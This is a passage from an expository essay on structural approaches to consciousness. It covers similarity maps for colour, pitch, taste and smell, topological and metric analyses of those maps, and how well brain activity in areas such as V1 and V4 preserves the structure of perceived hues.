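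Once lightness and saturation vary as well, the result is usually a lopsided three-dimensional solid. Shepard argued that natural selection had made human colour perception three-dimensional in response to the ways sunlight varies. Decock and van Brakel (2002), in *Which colour space(s) is Shepard talking about?*, reply that a single three-dimensional space of colour appearance conflicts with many results in colour science, and that there is too little evidence for Shepard's evolutionary explanation.

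The strongest evidence for three dimensions concerns matching. Normal human eyes have three types of cone, so three numbers are enough to specify which isolated lights look the same under fixed conditions. These matches don't determine how similar two different lights look, or how a colour looks when its surroundings change. Clark's examples of brown and gloss are hard to fit into a space for isolated lights, and changing only the background changes the distances between colours (the crispening effect). Shepard's three dimensions are therefore a reasonable description of plain colours on a fixed background, but Decock and van Brakel are right to resist treating it as the space of all colour experience.

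### Pitch, taste and smell

Pitch seems to need only one dimension, from low to high. But two notes an octave apart, the higher with twice the frequency of the lower, sound alike in a way that notes half an octave apart do not. In 1982 Shepard represented this with a helix that makes one turn per octave. A tone h octaves above some reference tone has the position

(r cos 2πh, r sin 2πh, c·h),

where r is the radius and c the rise per turn. The distance between two tones x octaves apart is then √(4r² sin² πx + c²x²). With r and c both equal to 1, tones an octave apart are at distance 1, and tones half an octave apart are at distance 2.06. More elaborate versions of Shepard's model add another circle to account for the similarity of notes a musical fifth apart.

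The helix never meets itself, so it can be straightened into a line by a homeomorphism and has the same topology as one. Any small enough neighbourhood of a tone contains only slightly higher and slightly lower tones. The similarity between tones an octave apart therefore appears only in the distances. Shepard had produced a real circle of pitches in 1964, using artificial tones made of many components an octave apart, with the middle components loudest. Raising every component by a semitone makes the tone sound higher, but after twelve steps the original tone returns. These tones vary in their place within the octave and have no definite height.

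A pitch helix built from Western listeners' judgements may not describe how everyone hears pitch. Nori Jacoby and colleagues reported in 2019 that when people in the United States sang back notes outside their vocal range, they tended to shift them by whole octaves. The Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon, did not. However, singing is not a similarity judgement, so the Tsimane' may hear a likeness between octaves that does not affect how they sing.

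In 1916 the German psychologist Hans Henning proposed arranging tastes in a tetrahedron, with sweet, sour, salty and bitter at the corners. A taste's position depends on its proportions of the four, so the tetrahedron leaves out overall intensity. Its topology depends on whether a taste can have all four components at once. If so, the tetrahedron is solid. If no taste can have more than three, only the surface remains, which is homeomorphic to a sphere. Most researchers now also accept umami, the savoury taste of broth, as a basic taste. If its share can vary independently of the others, the figure needs a fourth dimension.

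Smell is the least settled case. Henning modelled it as a prism with six primary odours at its corners. Paßler and Doerig report that he chose the six from descriptions he and two collaborators made on a walk through a botanical garden. His participants then arranged unlabelled odours in lines by similarity and removed any that did not fit. Henning treated the odours that regularly appeared at the ends of these lines as primaries. Some transitions, such as from spicy to flowery, seemed to involve only two primaries, so he placed them along an edge. Others, such as from spicy to fruity, ran through the body of the prism.

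In 1927 Forrest Dimmick objected that Henning had no statistical evidence for exactly six primaries. The instructions are also a problem, because participants told to form a line and discard the exceptions will produce a line whatever the shape of odour space. Later researchers used pairwise ratings and multidimensional scaling, but still disagree about the number of dimensions. In 2014 Caroline Bushdid and colleagues estimated from experiments with mixtures that people can distinguish more than a trillion odours. Markus Meister replied in 2015 that their calculation was invalid because they had assumed that odour space has many dimensions.

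### Matching two maps without labels

Researchers who compare two people's colour maps usually pair red with red and green with green, then check whether the distances agree. This assumes that a red stimulus produces corresponding experiences in both people, which is part of what the comparison should test. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, had an algorithm find the best correspondence between the maps from the distances alone.

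Their method is *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport*. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between colours i and j on one map, and D′ₖₗ the distance between colours k and l on the other. The algorithm looks for a table G, where Gᵢₖ is the strength of the match between i and k, that minimizes

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Gᵢₖ Gⱼₗ,

summed over all i, j, k and l. A correspondence scores well if it matches each pair of colours with a pair about equally far apart. An additional term spreads the matches out and makes the search easier. The algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the best result. Only then did they restore the labels to see which colours it had matched.

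The researchers collected online similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported colour blindness. A modified version of the Ishihara test, a standard test for colour blindness, confirmed those reports. Most of the second group probably had a red–green deficiency. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs of colours, so each map combined the answers of 128 people. The researchers drew 20 random pairs of groups for each type of comparison. The table shows how often, on average, the same colour was the best match or among the best three or five, along with the correlation between the two groups' distances in one example.

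| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | – |

When matching colours between groups with typical vision, the algorithm picked the exact shade about half the time, but the correct shade was nearly always among its five best matches. A colour's neighbourhood on the colour map is therefore easier to recover than the exact colour.

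The failure to match typical with colour-blind groups provides information that the correlation of 0.66 between them does not. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, matching accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to chance. Kawakita and colleagues think the matching failed because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map, even though the two maps are broadly similar.

The method would fail on the plain ring of eight hues for a different reason. Eight rotations and eight reflections preserve every distance in the ring, so sixteen correspondences fit perfectly, but only one matches every hue with itself. The success with 93 colours therefore indicates that the real map is asymmetric enough for distances to identify most colours at least roughly. This is evidence against inversions that would noticeably change people's judgements, but not against inversions that would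 leave every judgement the same.

The matches between groups with typical vision are weaker evidence about individuals than the percentages suggest. If one person in ten had their experiences of yellow and blue swapped, each random group of 128 would contain about thirteen such people, and the two averaged maps would still match. Kawakita and colleagues make no claim about individuals, and estimate that matching them reliably would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

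*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* used the same method to compare human judgements with LAB, a standard three-dimensional colour space intended to make equal distances look like equal differences. Only 4.30% of the colours matched correctly, against 1.08% by chance. The rate for RGB, the space of red, green and blue screen values, was 5.38%. These low rates give Decock and van Brakel some support, since a widely used three-dimensional space does not reproduce the pattern of people's ratings. But they don't show that three dimensions are too few, because the number of dimensions could be right and the distances wrong. LAB works best for small differences, and most pairs among the 93 colours differ a great deal. The maps in *Is my "red" your "red"?* don't depend on three dimensions being enough, because the researchers fitted them in 20 dimensions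 and reduced them to three only for display.

### Children and adults

Young children cannot describe their experiences in detail, but they can judge whether two colours look alike. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues showed pairs from a set of nine colours to Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults. Participants rated each pair on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". About half of the three-year-olds finished the task and gave reliable answers. The pattern of similarities was nearly the same across ages and in both countries, even though children's use of colour words changes greatly over these years. The researchers also reported that children's judgements of some pairs gradually became more like adults'.

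Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that these changes could be due to careless answers. Suppose every adult gives red and blue the lowest of four scores, 1. If a three-year-old sees the colours as adults do but answers at random 20% of the time, the child's average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3, because random answers average 2.5. A twelve-year-old who answers at random 5% of the time averages 1.075. The score falls with age although the colours look the same to everyone. Bosten and Franklin simulated children by adding such noise to real adults' answers, plus some extra scatter that decreased with age, and reproduced the reported trends.

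This undermines the evidence for change but not the main result. If adding noise to adults' answers makes them look like children's, the underlying similarities may be the same in both groups, and Moriguchi and colleagues maintain in their published reply that the two structures are alike. However, nine colours are a coarse sample, and Kyoto University notes that more colours and more cultures need to be studied. The study also compared children with adults by correlating each child's ratings with the adult average for the same pairs, which is a less demanding test than matching without labels.

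Bosten and Franklin also object to the claim that the study measured qualia. Earlier researchers had applied multidimensional scaling to children's colour judgements without calling the results maps of qualia. Models of the eye's basic colour signals account well for similarity ratings, and a change at any stage from the cones to the cortex could alter the ratings. Similarity tasks therefore cannot isolate a process specific to qualia. The ratings could still reflect colour experience, since that experience may depend on those early signals. But we could not tell from a change in the ratings whether the change began in the eye or in whatever processes give rise to experience.

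### What a match leaves open

Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that two people whose maps cannot be matched must have different colour experiences, but they say that a match does not guarantee the same experiences. Even inferring a difference from mismatched maps requires the ratings to reflect experience. Participants may also draw on what they know about colours, such as that red and orange are both "warm". Two people with the same experiences could therefore produce different maps because they understood the task differently.

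Large language models can estimate how similar two colours are from their numerical codes, and the resulting map can be matched with that of people with typical vision. Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude from this that the models have colour experiences. A system can evidently produce a map with the right structure because it has learned how people describe colours.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen attributes a stronger view to the researchers, that people with the same overall structure have identical experiences. He objects that two people who experience red differently may also experience every other colour differently, and the structure could still be the same. This is the problem of inverted qualia again. It is an objection to the stronger view and to some of the press coverage, but it does not refute the claim that matching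 structure is necessary for identical experiences.

A match on part of a structure establishes even less. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes comparing people's structures first as wholes and then in parts. It uses symmetries to divide a structure into *orbits*, sets of points that the symmetries can carry into one another. Treating each orbit as a single point gives the *quotient space*. For example, suppose colours formed a cylinder, with hue around it and lightness along it. Turning the cylinder changes the hue but not the lightness, so each ring of hues is an orbit and the quotient space is the scale of lightness. Two people could agree completely about lightness even if reds and greens were much closer together for one of them, as they were for the colour-blind groups.

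Colour maps cover only part of the structure that Stanley's proposal concerns. Fleming and Shea suggest that different kinds of experience fall into separate spaces if people cannot make consistent comparisons between them. Two objects may be alike in colour or in size, but people may not experience any similarity between one object's colour and the other's size. People can still match sounds with shapes when asked, so their answers do not prove that they experience a similarity. Kawakita and colleagues propose large tables of comparisons both within and between senses. Such a table would put all the items on one map, but the map would represent a single space of experience only if the comparisons between senses reflect felt similarity.

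Lee-Youngzie and colleagues take a different approach to joining local maps. They link each part of an experience to measurements of its qualities and state conditions under which the parts fit together into a whole. So far they have applied the framework to visual space, and they leave open how strongly the qualities of the parts determine the quality of the whole. In *Sport Qualia*, Kuwamizu, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026) propose using similarity judgements to map what athletes feel, without choosing the dimensions in advance, and comparing the maps of coaches, elite athletes and beginners. This would extend the method to experiences that combine movement, effort and mood, but they have not yet reported any maps.

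### Loops that appear at a chosen scale

Each of these maps has finitely many points, so every point is isolated under the map's metric, and the eight hues have the same topology as eight separate points on a line. The octagon looks like a ring only because the viewer joins neighbouring dots and imagines further hues between them. *Persistent homology* joins the points explicitly, at every scale.

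In its most common form, the method joins two points whenever their dissimilarity is at most some number ε. It fills in a triangle whenever all three corners are joined, and does the same for larger sets of points. It then counts the separate pieces, the loops that enclose an unfilled hole, and the higher-dimensional holes, such as the hollow inside a sphere. As ε grows, holes appear and later fill in, and the method records the values of ε at which each hole does so.

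For the eight hues, the steps are these:

- Below ε = 1, there are eight separate pieces.
- At ε = 1, neighbours join and form one loop.
- At ε = 2, hues two steps apart join and narrow triangles fill in along the ring, but the middle stays open.
- At ε = 3, triangles such as 0, 3, 6 go all the way round the ring, and the loop fills in.

The loop therefore lasts from 1 to 3. Points in a line produce no loop at any scale, so the method distinguishes the two arrangements without treating the finite sets as a line and a ring.

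The method can also produce features that nobody would attribute to experience. At ε = 3, each hue is joined to every other hue except its opposite. The loop is gone, but the figure now has a hole one dimension higher than the hollow inside a sphere. This hole fills in at ε = 4. It results from the rule for filling in triangles and larger sets, and is not evidence that hue has an extra dimension.

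Researchers usually give more weight to holes that last over a wide range of scales, and a mathematical result supports this. If every dissimilarity changes by at most e, the scales at which each hole begins and ends also move by at most e, except that brief holes may appear or disappear. The loop among the eight hues lasts for 2 units, so it survives any errors smaller than 1. Small random errors can create loops too, but only short-lived ones.

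Persistent homology is less sensitive to diminishing returns than metric scaling. Taking the square root of every dissimilarity leaves their order unchanged, so the same joins and triangles appear in the same order, but the loop now lasts only from 1 to 1.73. The order of the judgements therefore determines which holes appear, but not how long they last. The method also does not need the triangle inequality.

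Gaps in the sample matter more. If hue 7 is missing, hues 6 and 0 are two steps apart, so the loop begins at 2 instead of 1 and still ends at 3. If hues 6 and 7 are both missing, no loop appears, because the joins that would close the gap appear at the same scale as the triangles that fill the loop. Ekman's colours had a gap where the purples belong, and a wide enough gap would hide a ring of hues.

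Additional colours can also shorten the loop. Suppose the experimenter includes a grey that is two steps from every hue. At ε = 2 the grey joins to all eight hues, and the triangles between it and neighbouring hues fill in the ring, so the loop lasts only from ε = 1 to ε = 2. One would expect this if the ring is the outer edge of a solid space of colours, in which any hue can fade to grey.

Researchers have applied these methods to brain recordings more often than to similarity judgements, but one example comes from smell. In 2018 Yuansheng Zhou, Brian Smith and Tatyana Sharpee counted holes at successive thresholds and compared the counts with those from points scattered at random in spaces of known geometry. They concluded that odours that occur together in nature and people's descriptions of smells both fit a three-dimensional *hyperbolic* space. In such a space, the volume around any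 point grows exponentially with distance, which suits data that branch like a tree. But hyperbolic space is homeomorphic to ordinary three-dimensional space, and neither has any holes. The holes in the samples came from how a finite set of points was spread out, so they were evidence about distances in odour space, not about its topology.

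## Whether the brain preserves the neighbourhoods

A similarity map summarizes what people report, and their brains produce the reports. Many neuroscientists therefore expect to find the same map in the brain, with similar experiences accompanying similar patterns of activity. To compare patterns, they treat the firing rates of n neurons as the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space. In brain scans, the coordinates are the responses of voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. According to Fleming and Shea, a core claim of this research is that the distances between these points account for how similar experiences are.

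The topology of brain activity is easier to settle than the topology of experience, because a space of firing rates has finitely many dimensions and every norm on such a space gives the same open sets. It is not yet known how experiences map into this space.

### From hues to patterns

Suppose that under fixed conditions each hue comes with one pattern of activity, after averaging out random variation between trials. The function from hues to patterns may preserve more or less of the structure of hue:

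- It is continuous if the difference between the patterns shrinks to zero as the hues become more and more alike.
- It is a homeomorphism onto the patterns that occur if, in addition, different hues have different patterns, and hues become more alike whenever their patterns do.
- It preserves distances if the distance between two patterns is always the same multiple of the dissimilarity between the hues.

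A single neuron that fires faster as the hue approaches yellow meets only the first condition, because orange and yellowish green, which lie on either side of yellow, can produce the same firing rate. Grid cells, which help animals find their way, are a real example. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) cites a finding that the activity patterns of these cells form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The pattern repeats as the animal moves across a flat floor, so inferring the floor's shape from these cells alone would give the wrong answer.

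Two neurons can meet the second condition without the third. Suppose their firing rates differ from their usual levels by (10, 0) for red, (−10, 0) for green, (0, 1) for yellow and (0, −1) for blue, and the other hues fill in the long, thin ellipse through these points. Neighbouring hues then have neighbouring patterns around the whole ring. But the pattern for yellow is only 2 away from the pattern for blue and about 10 away from the one for red, although yellow is closer to red than to blue on the hue ring.

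To support continuity, an experimenter has to show that the patterns differ less and less as the hues get closer, or that the pattern for an untested hue can be predicted from those of neighbouring hues. Identifying hues from their patterns, known as *decoding*, shows that different hues have different patterns. For a complete ring of hues, continuity and distinct patterns are enough for a homeomorphism, because a continuous one-to-one function on a closed ring always has a continuous inverse. The 24-hour dial is not a counterexample, because the day stops just short of the next midnight and so is not a closed ring. A homeomorphism need not preserve distances, and most experiments test only whether the distances come in the right order.

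### Comparing two tables

The usual test of that order is *representational similarity analysis*, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008. The steps are these:

1. Show a participant each stimulus many times and average the responses to it.
2. Calculate how much the patterns for each pair of stimuli differ, and enter the results in a dissimilarity table.
3. Make a second table for the same stimuli from similarity judgements, or from a model that predicts the dissimilarities.
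4. Correlate the entries of the two tables, often by rank.
5. Repeat the calculation with resampled data or shuffled labels to estimate how easily chance could produce the result.

Each table covers 28 pairs for eight hues. The method does not match individual neurons with dimensions of experience, so it can compare brains that are wired differently. Kob also values it because researchers don't have to decide how many dimensions either space has.

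It does not test topology, though. In the example with two neurons, suppose people rate the dissimilarity of each neighbouring pair of the four hues as 1 and of each opposite pair as 2. The neural distance is smallest between yellow and blue, intermediate for the four neighbouring pairs, and largest between red and green. The rank correlation between the two tables is zero, yet the function from hues to patterns is a homeomorphism. A high correlation would not establish continuity either, because it is calculated only from the stimuli in the experiment.

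The result also depends on how the researcher measures the difference between patterns. Suppose two neurons respond to three stimuli with (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 1). By straight-line distance, the first pattern is closer to the third (1.41) than to the second (2.24). By angle, the first and second patterns are identical, because the second is the first doubled. The first and third are 37 degrees apart. Kob concedes that there are very many possible measures and that choosing one is not simple.

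The choice of measure can affect the topology as well as the order, because the angle, unlike a norm, merges all patterns that differ only in strength. Applied to Stanley's cone, it would shrink each ray of fainter and stronger experiences to a point. Some evidence supports ignoring overall strength. Fleming and Shea describe recordings from inside the skull in which activity dropped quickly while patients kept looking at an image, but the similarities between the patterns for different images stayed the same. If the image kept looking the same, its appearance did not depend on overall strength. But if the brain registers loudness by how strongly neurons fire, a measure that ignores strength will put quiet and loud versions of the same sound in the same place.

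### Hue order in the visual cortex

The best-known study of colour shows that colours can be decoded from activity in a brain area even when similar colours do not produce similar activity there. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned five people while they looked at slowly drifting gratings in eight hues. The hues had the same lightness and were equally spaced around a ring in the standard colour space LAB. Each grating appeared for 1.5 seconds. Throughout, the participants watched a stream of letters in the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever a black K followed a white K, so the colour of the gratings was irrelevant to their task.

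The researchers could decode hue from several areas, and did best with V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. When they combined the data from 18 sessions, a classifier identified the hue from V1 more than 80% of the time, compared with about 25% for the motion area MT+ and 12.5% by chance. An area's average response did not reliably distinguish the hues, so the information was in the pattern across voxels.

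They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which patterns vary most. In V4 and VO1, which lie further along the visual pathway, the first two directions were enough to arrange the hues in their perceived order, with similar colours evoking the most similar patterns. No other area, including V1, showed this order.

Brouwer and Heeger also fitted a model in which each voxel's response is a smooth function of hue, built from six broad curves. The model could reconstruct hues it had not been trained on. This is better evidence for continuity than the plots, because it shows that a new hue's pattern can be roughly predicted from the patterns for other hues. But neighbouring hues were 45 degrees apart on the ring, so the experiment could have missed small jumps.

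The results are consistent with both V4 and V1 preserving the neighbourhoods of hue. If V1's average response changes continuously with the light, and no two lights on the ring produce the same response, then the patterns in V1 also form a closed loop homeomorphic to the ring. A loop in a space of many dimensions can look like a tangle when only two directions are plotted. V1 failed a test of which hues are closest, but like the thin ellipse, it could fail that test while preserving every neighbourhood.

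The same reasoning applies to the eye. As the light moves around the ring of hues, the responses of the three types of cone presumably change continuously and return to where they began. The retina would then preserve the neighbourhoods of hue too, at least for plain colours on a fixed background, yet few people think that colour experience takes place there. So showing that part of the brain preserves the neighbourhoods is not enough to show that experience takes place in it. A better test would use cases in which the colour a person sees in a patch changes while the light from the patch stays the same. Wallach's disc, for example, looks darker when the ring around it brightens.

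Individual differences offer another way to separate experience from the stimulus, since the two tables might agree only because judgements and neural patterns both depend on what is on the screen. Kob cites a 2014 study by Ian Charest and colleagues in which each person's neural similarities helped to explain what was peculiar to that person's judgements. Everyone saw the same stimuli, so the stimuli cannot account for this individual link.

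### Monkeys, tuning curves and the first moments of a colour

Recordings from monkeys only partly match the human scans. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* describes small patches of cortex that each respond most strongly to one hue. In V2 and V4, these patches often lie in lines or rings that follow the order of the hues. However, decoding improved from V1 to V2 to V4, whereas in the human scans it was best in V1. The monkey study measured activity in the surface layers of the cortex and used hues from a space based on cone signals, so the results are not directly comparable.

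In *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) compared recordings from colour-selective cells around V4 with simulated populations whose cells responded to wider or narrower ranges of colour. Kob counts the study among those that support a match between neural and perceived similarity.

The width of these ranges affects the distances. Suppose there is one neuron for each degree of the hue ring, and each fires when the hue is within 30 degrees of its own. Two hues 20 degrees apart then differ in 40 neurons, since 20 have stopped firing and 20 others have started. Hues 60 degrees apart share no active neurons and differ in 120, and moving them further apart, even to 180 degrees, doesn't change that number. Goodman's count of matching qualia levels off in the same way. A population like this would preserve the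 neighbourhoods but would not reflect the fact that red is more like yellow than like green.

The distances between the brain's responses to different colours also change within a fraction of a second. Goddard and Mullen (2025), in *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography*, recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, which gives much finer timing than a scanner. Eight participants saw 14 hues, each at three levels of luminance, in more than 3,800 trials per person. In one task they pressed a key when the same colour appeared twice in a row. In the other they pressed it when two colours in a row belonged to the same category, such as green.

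The researchers compared the neural dissimilarities with three models, one based on cone signals, one on perceived differences and one on colour categories. All three correlated with the data, which is unsurprising since all three put similar hues together. They differed in what each alone could explain. In both tasks, the neural patterns first grouped the hues into broad categories and later separated the hues within each group.

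There is therefore no single table of neural distances to compare with people's judgements. The experience of a colour may also start out coarse and become precise, like Lee's object, which looks merely red before it comes into focus as crimson. Or only the later activity may correspond to the experience. The early grouping need not change the topology, because hues in a group can be close together without being identical.

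Attention also affects the neural distances between colours. Goddard and Mullen report that Brouwer and Heeger found in 2013 that responses to hues in V4 and VO1 clustered by category, especially when participants were naming the colours instead of attending to something else. If colours look the same whether or not we are naming them, then neural distances in these areas can change without a change in experience.

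According to Neuroscience News' *Activity Patterns in the Brain Are Specific to the Color You See*, brain activity differs more between light and dark versions of warm hues than between light and dark versions of cool ones. If neural distances follow experience, people should judge a light and a dark orange to be less alike than a light and a dark blue that differ in luminance by the same amount.

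Smith (2026), in *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, reviews work on several senses and concludes that distances between neural states track the similarity of experiences. The review covers representative studies but does not pool their results, so it gives no overall estimate of how closely the two correspond. It also lists pitch as having a cyclic topology. That fits a note's position within the octave but not Shepard's helix, which also includes pitch height.

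### Topology above a threshold

None of these colour studies set out to measure topology. Lin and Kriegeskorte developed a version of representational similarity analysis that does. They reasoned that very small neural distances are mostly noise, and that variation among very large ones may be peculiar to individual brains. They therefore choose a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and replace each distance d with

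- 0 if d ≤ l;
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between l and u;
- 1 if d ≥ u.

When l and u are close together, the new table records little more than which stimuli are neighbours. When l is 0 and u is the largest distance, it keeps all the original information. For the ring of eight hues, with l = 1 and u = 3, hues one, two, three and four steps apart get the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.

To show what the method can detect, Lin and Kriegeskorte simulated 40 stimuli along a figure of eight. In one version the curve crosses itself in the middle and encloses two holes, while in another the strands narrowly miss each other, leaving one hole. The ordinary tables of distances are almost the same for both versions because only a few points have moved slightly. The difference is much clearer in a table of shortest paths through neighbouring points, because the crossing provides a short cut.

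They then tested the method on scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 images of faces, objects and places. They tried to identify eight visual areas in each person by comparing that person's tables with the average tables of everyone else. Tables that recorded mainly neighbours did about as well as tables that kept most of the distances (p = 0.434). The best thresholds were 40% and 65% of the way up the ranking of distances, which means that much of the variation among the smallest and largest distances was unnecessary for this task.

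The result is encouraging for the view that neighbourhoods matter more than exact distances, but it did not test neighbourhoods in the mathematical sense. A topology concerns what happens as differences shrink towards zero, whereas here two images counted as neighbours if the difference between them fell below a threshold. Tables sensitive only to the closest pairs did significantly worse than either of the other two kinds (p of about 0.005 in both comparisons), and scans are least reliable at the small distances on which the topology depends. Also, the task was to recognize areas of the brain, not to predict which images people find similar.

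A lower threshold above zero brings back the problem of matching, because each stimulus is then at distance zero from its neighbours. On the ring of eight hues with l = 1, each step between neighbours has length zero, so the shortest path between any two hues does too, and the ring collapses to a point. Lin and Kriegeskorte saw the same effect when they used shortest paths to identify the layers of artificial neural networks, and accuracy fell sharply as l rose. In the same networks, tables that kept the distances did better than tables of neighbours when the noise was high.

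They recommend the topological version mainly for theories that predict a topology. For example, lines at every angle should produce patterns of brain activity that form a circle. The circle may be stretched around vertical and horizontal, which the brain registers more precisely, so a theory could be right about the topology and wrong about the distances. Earlier work they cite found that activity in V1 has the topology of a sphere, with the orientation of a visual pattern running around it and the fineness of its detail running from pole to pole. A ring of orientations and a scale of fineness would ordinarily give a cylinder, but they give a sphere if orientation stops making a difference at both ends of the scale.

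### A constraint on where experience arises

Neurophenomenal structuralism uses such comparisons to search for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain processes that are sufficient for an experience. In 2021 the philosophers Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre proposed that the neural basis of a type of experience must share the structure of the space that experience belongs to. Lyre developed the position further in 2022. This standard makes V4, but not V1, a candidate for the neural basis of colour experience, even though V1 carries more information about colour.

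The constraint lets researchers look for neural correlates without having to sort trials in which people saw a stimulus from trials in which they did not. Researchers usually compare the two kinds of trial, but they disagree about how to tell them apart. Under the structural approach, they can show every stimulus clearly and ask which brain areas reproduce the similarities between experiences. The approach does not require the relational identity thesis. Kob defends the approach purely as a method, and Fleming and Shea agree that similarities can guide the search even if the thesis is false.

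But whether V1 is excluded depends on which structure the neural basis has to share. Kob writes of a mismatch in topological structure, but V1 has no such mismatch if the argument about closed loops is right. The constraint excludes V1 only if it requires similar distances, or at least distances in a similar order. Structuralists can require this, but then they need to defend their measure of distance, and the claim that similar experiences lie close together is not enough to exclude V1.

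The constraint may also be too easy to satisfy. Newman's problem applies here as well, because the brain has so many parts that someone free to pick any relation among them will always find a ring that corresponds to the hues. Kob follows one of Russell's answers and specifies the relevant relations in advance, using felt similarity for experiences and distance between activity patterns for the brain.

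This answer works if researchers keep to it. The experiment determines which pattern belongs to which hue, because each pattern is the response to a particular stimulus. Eight patterns can be assigned to eight places on a ring in 40,320 ways, and only 16 of them, the rotations and reflections of the correct ring, put the hues in the right cyclic order. A random arrangement therefore has a 1 in 2,520 chance of being correct. But a researcher who tried a hundred independent combinations of brain area, distance measure and number of dimensions would have about a 4% chance of finding a correct ring by accident. Choosing the measure after seeing the results brings back a milder form of Newman's problem.

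### Whether the brain uses the similarities

A brain area may contain the right similarities without any other part of the brain responding to them. Paßler and Doerig illustrate this with a *winner-take-all* mechanism. Suppose that similar colours produce overlapping patterns in V4, but the next stage registers only the most active group of cells. Orange, red and blue then become three separate signals, all equally different from one another. A scientist with a scanner could still see the similarities in V4, but they would not affect what the person says or does.

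They argue that if people's answers reflect the structure of their experience, and that structure mirrors something in the brain, then the neural structure must shape the answers in a way that preserves the similarities. Qasim Zaidi and Bevil Conway suggested in 2019 that the brain actually uses something like winner-take-all for colour. If V4 works that way, the similarities people report must come from somewhere else.

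By the same argument, the physical layout of the cortex is not in itself evidence that the brain preserves the similarities among hues. The hue patches in the monkeys' V4 are arranged in hue order, but moving a neuron would make no difference to later processing if all its connections stayed the same. The arrangement may simply keep the wiring short.

Kob thinks there is evidence that the brain does use similarities between patterns. In experiments by Michael Cohen and colleagues, participants had to find an image from one category among images from another, and they took longer when the neural patterns for the two categories were more similar. Later areas need not read off the whole space for this to happen, because similar patterns tend to have similar effects on whatever receives them. This explanation assumes that the next stage of processing is continuous, and winner-take-all processing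 violates that assumption wherever a slight change in the pattern produces a new winner.

Paßler and Doerig add that the same structure can represent different things. A two-dimensional space of patterns might represent colours, with one axis from red to green and the other from yellow to blue. With different connections, it might represent emotions, with one axis from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. The space itself does not determine which it represents. This is a problem for anyone who wants the local structure to explain what an experience is like, but the claim about neighbourhoods can still be true of both spaces.

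### What each theory of consciousness needs

If neural similarity matters for experience, theories of consciousness have to specify where in the brain it matters. Fleming and Shea examine this question using what they call the *quality space hypothesis*, the idea that experiencing similarities is part of what an experience is like. The hypothesis has two versions.

In the weaker version, a person experiences only the relations among qualities that are present, such as the contrast between a red book and a green tree. The experience does not display the whole range of possible qualities, just as a single thermometer reading does not display the range of possible mercury levels. In the stronger version, the whole space affects each experience, much as a dot on a phone's map shows where the user is relative to everything else. If the map were larger or smaller, the dot would convey something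 different. On this version, a creature that could only ever see one kind of flash would not see it as having any particular colour.

*Localist* theories, which place consciousness in the sensory areas, can accommodate either version. The neuroscientist Rafael Malach, for example, proposes that connections between neighbouring neurons in a sensory area embody its whole quality space. Other theories add a further stage. In Stanislas Dehaene's version of the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex encodes it again and broadcasts it. In Rosenthal's higher-order theory, it becomes conscious when a thought represents the sensory state. The second encoding would then have to contain the similarities, and it is hard to see how it could reproduce the whole space every time someone sees a colour. "Lean" versions of both kinds of theory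 avoid this problem because the added stage only selects or shares the sensory pattern, without copying it.

According to localist and lean theories, the order of the hues in V4 is direct evidence about experience. According to the others, it matters only if the second encoding has the same order. Fleming and Shea report that it is unclear whether the prefrontal cortex contains a quality space. Its patterns can stretch a dimension that matters for the current task and compress one that does not. This preserves neighbourhoods unless a dimension shrinks to zero, in which case stimuli that differ only in that dimension become the same point.

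The stronger version predicts that if an experimenter removed part of the space and then recreated exactly the same local pattern, the experience would be different. Fleming and Shea find a hint of this in a study in which training strengthened the connections between two places in the visual field and changed how far apart other, untrained places looked. But the training may also have changed the patterns at those places, in which case the weaker version explains the result equally well.

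The decisive experiment may be impossible to interpret. If the local pattern stays the same and everything that receives it responds as before, the person will give the same report whether or not the experience has changed. Paßler and Doerig raise this objection to integrated information theory, according to which silencing neurons that are already inactive can alter an experience. The prediction can be tested only if removing part of the space also changes how the rest of the brain responds.

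### Similarity without awareness

The structural constraint would be of limited use if unconscious processing had the same structure. Rosenthal holds that it does, because he thinks the same qualities occur with and without awareness. From this view, Wiese (2018), in *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness*, concludes that a map of such qualities cannot reveal what is special about conscious perception. The map would describe what conscious and unconscious states have in common.

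Kob considers it more plausible that a distinctive structure emerges when perception becomes conscious. People with blindsight, who respond to things they say they cannot see, perform very differently from other people on a range of visual tasks, which suggests that the similarities behind their responses also differ. He acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce, because clear neural signals are hard to record for stimuli that people do not consciously see.

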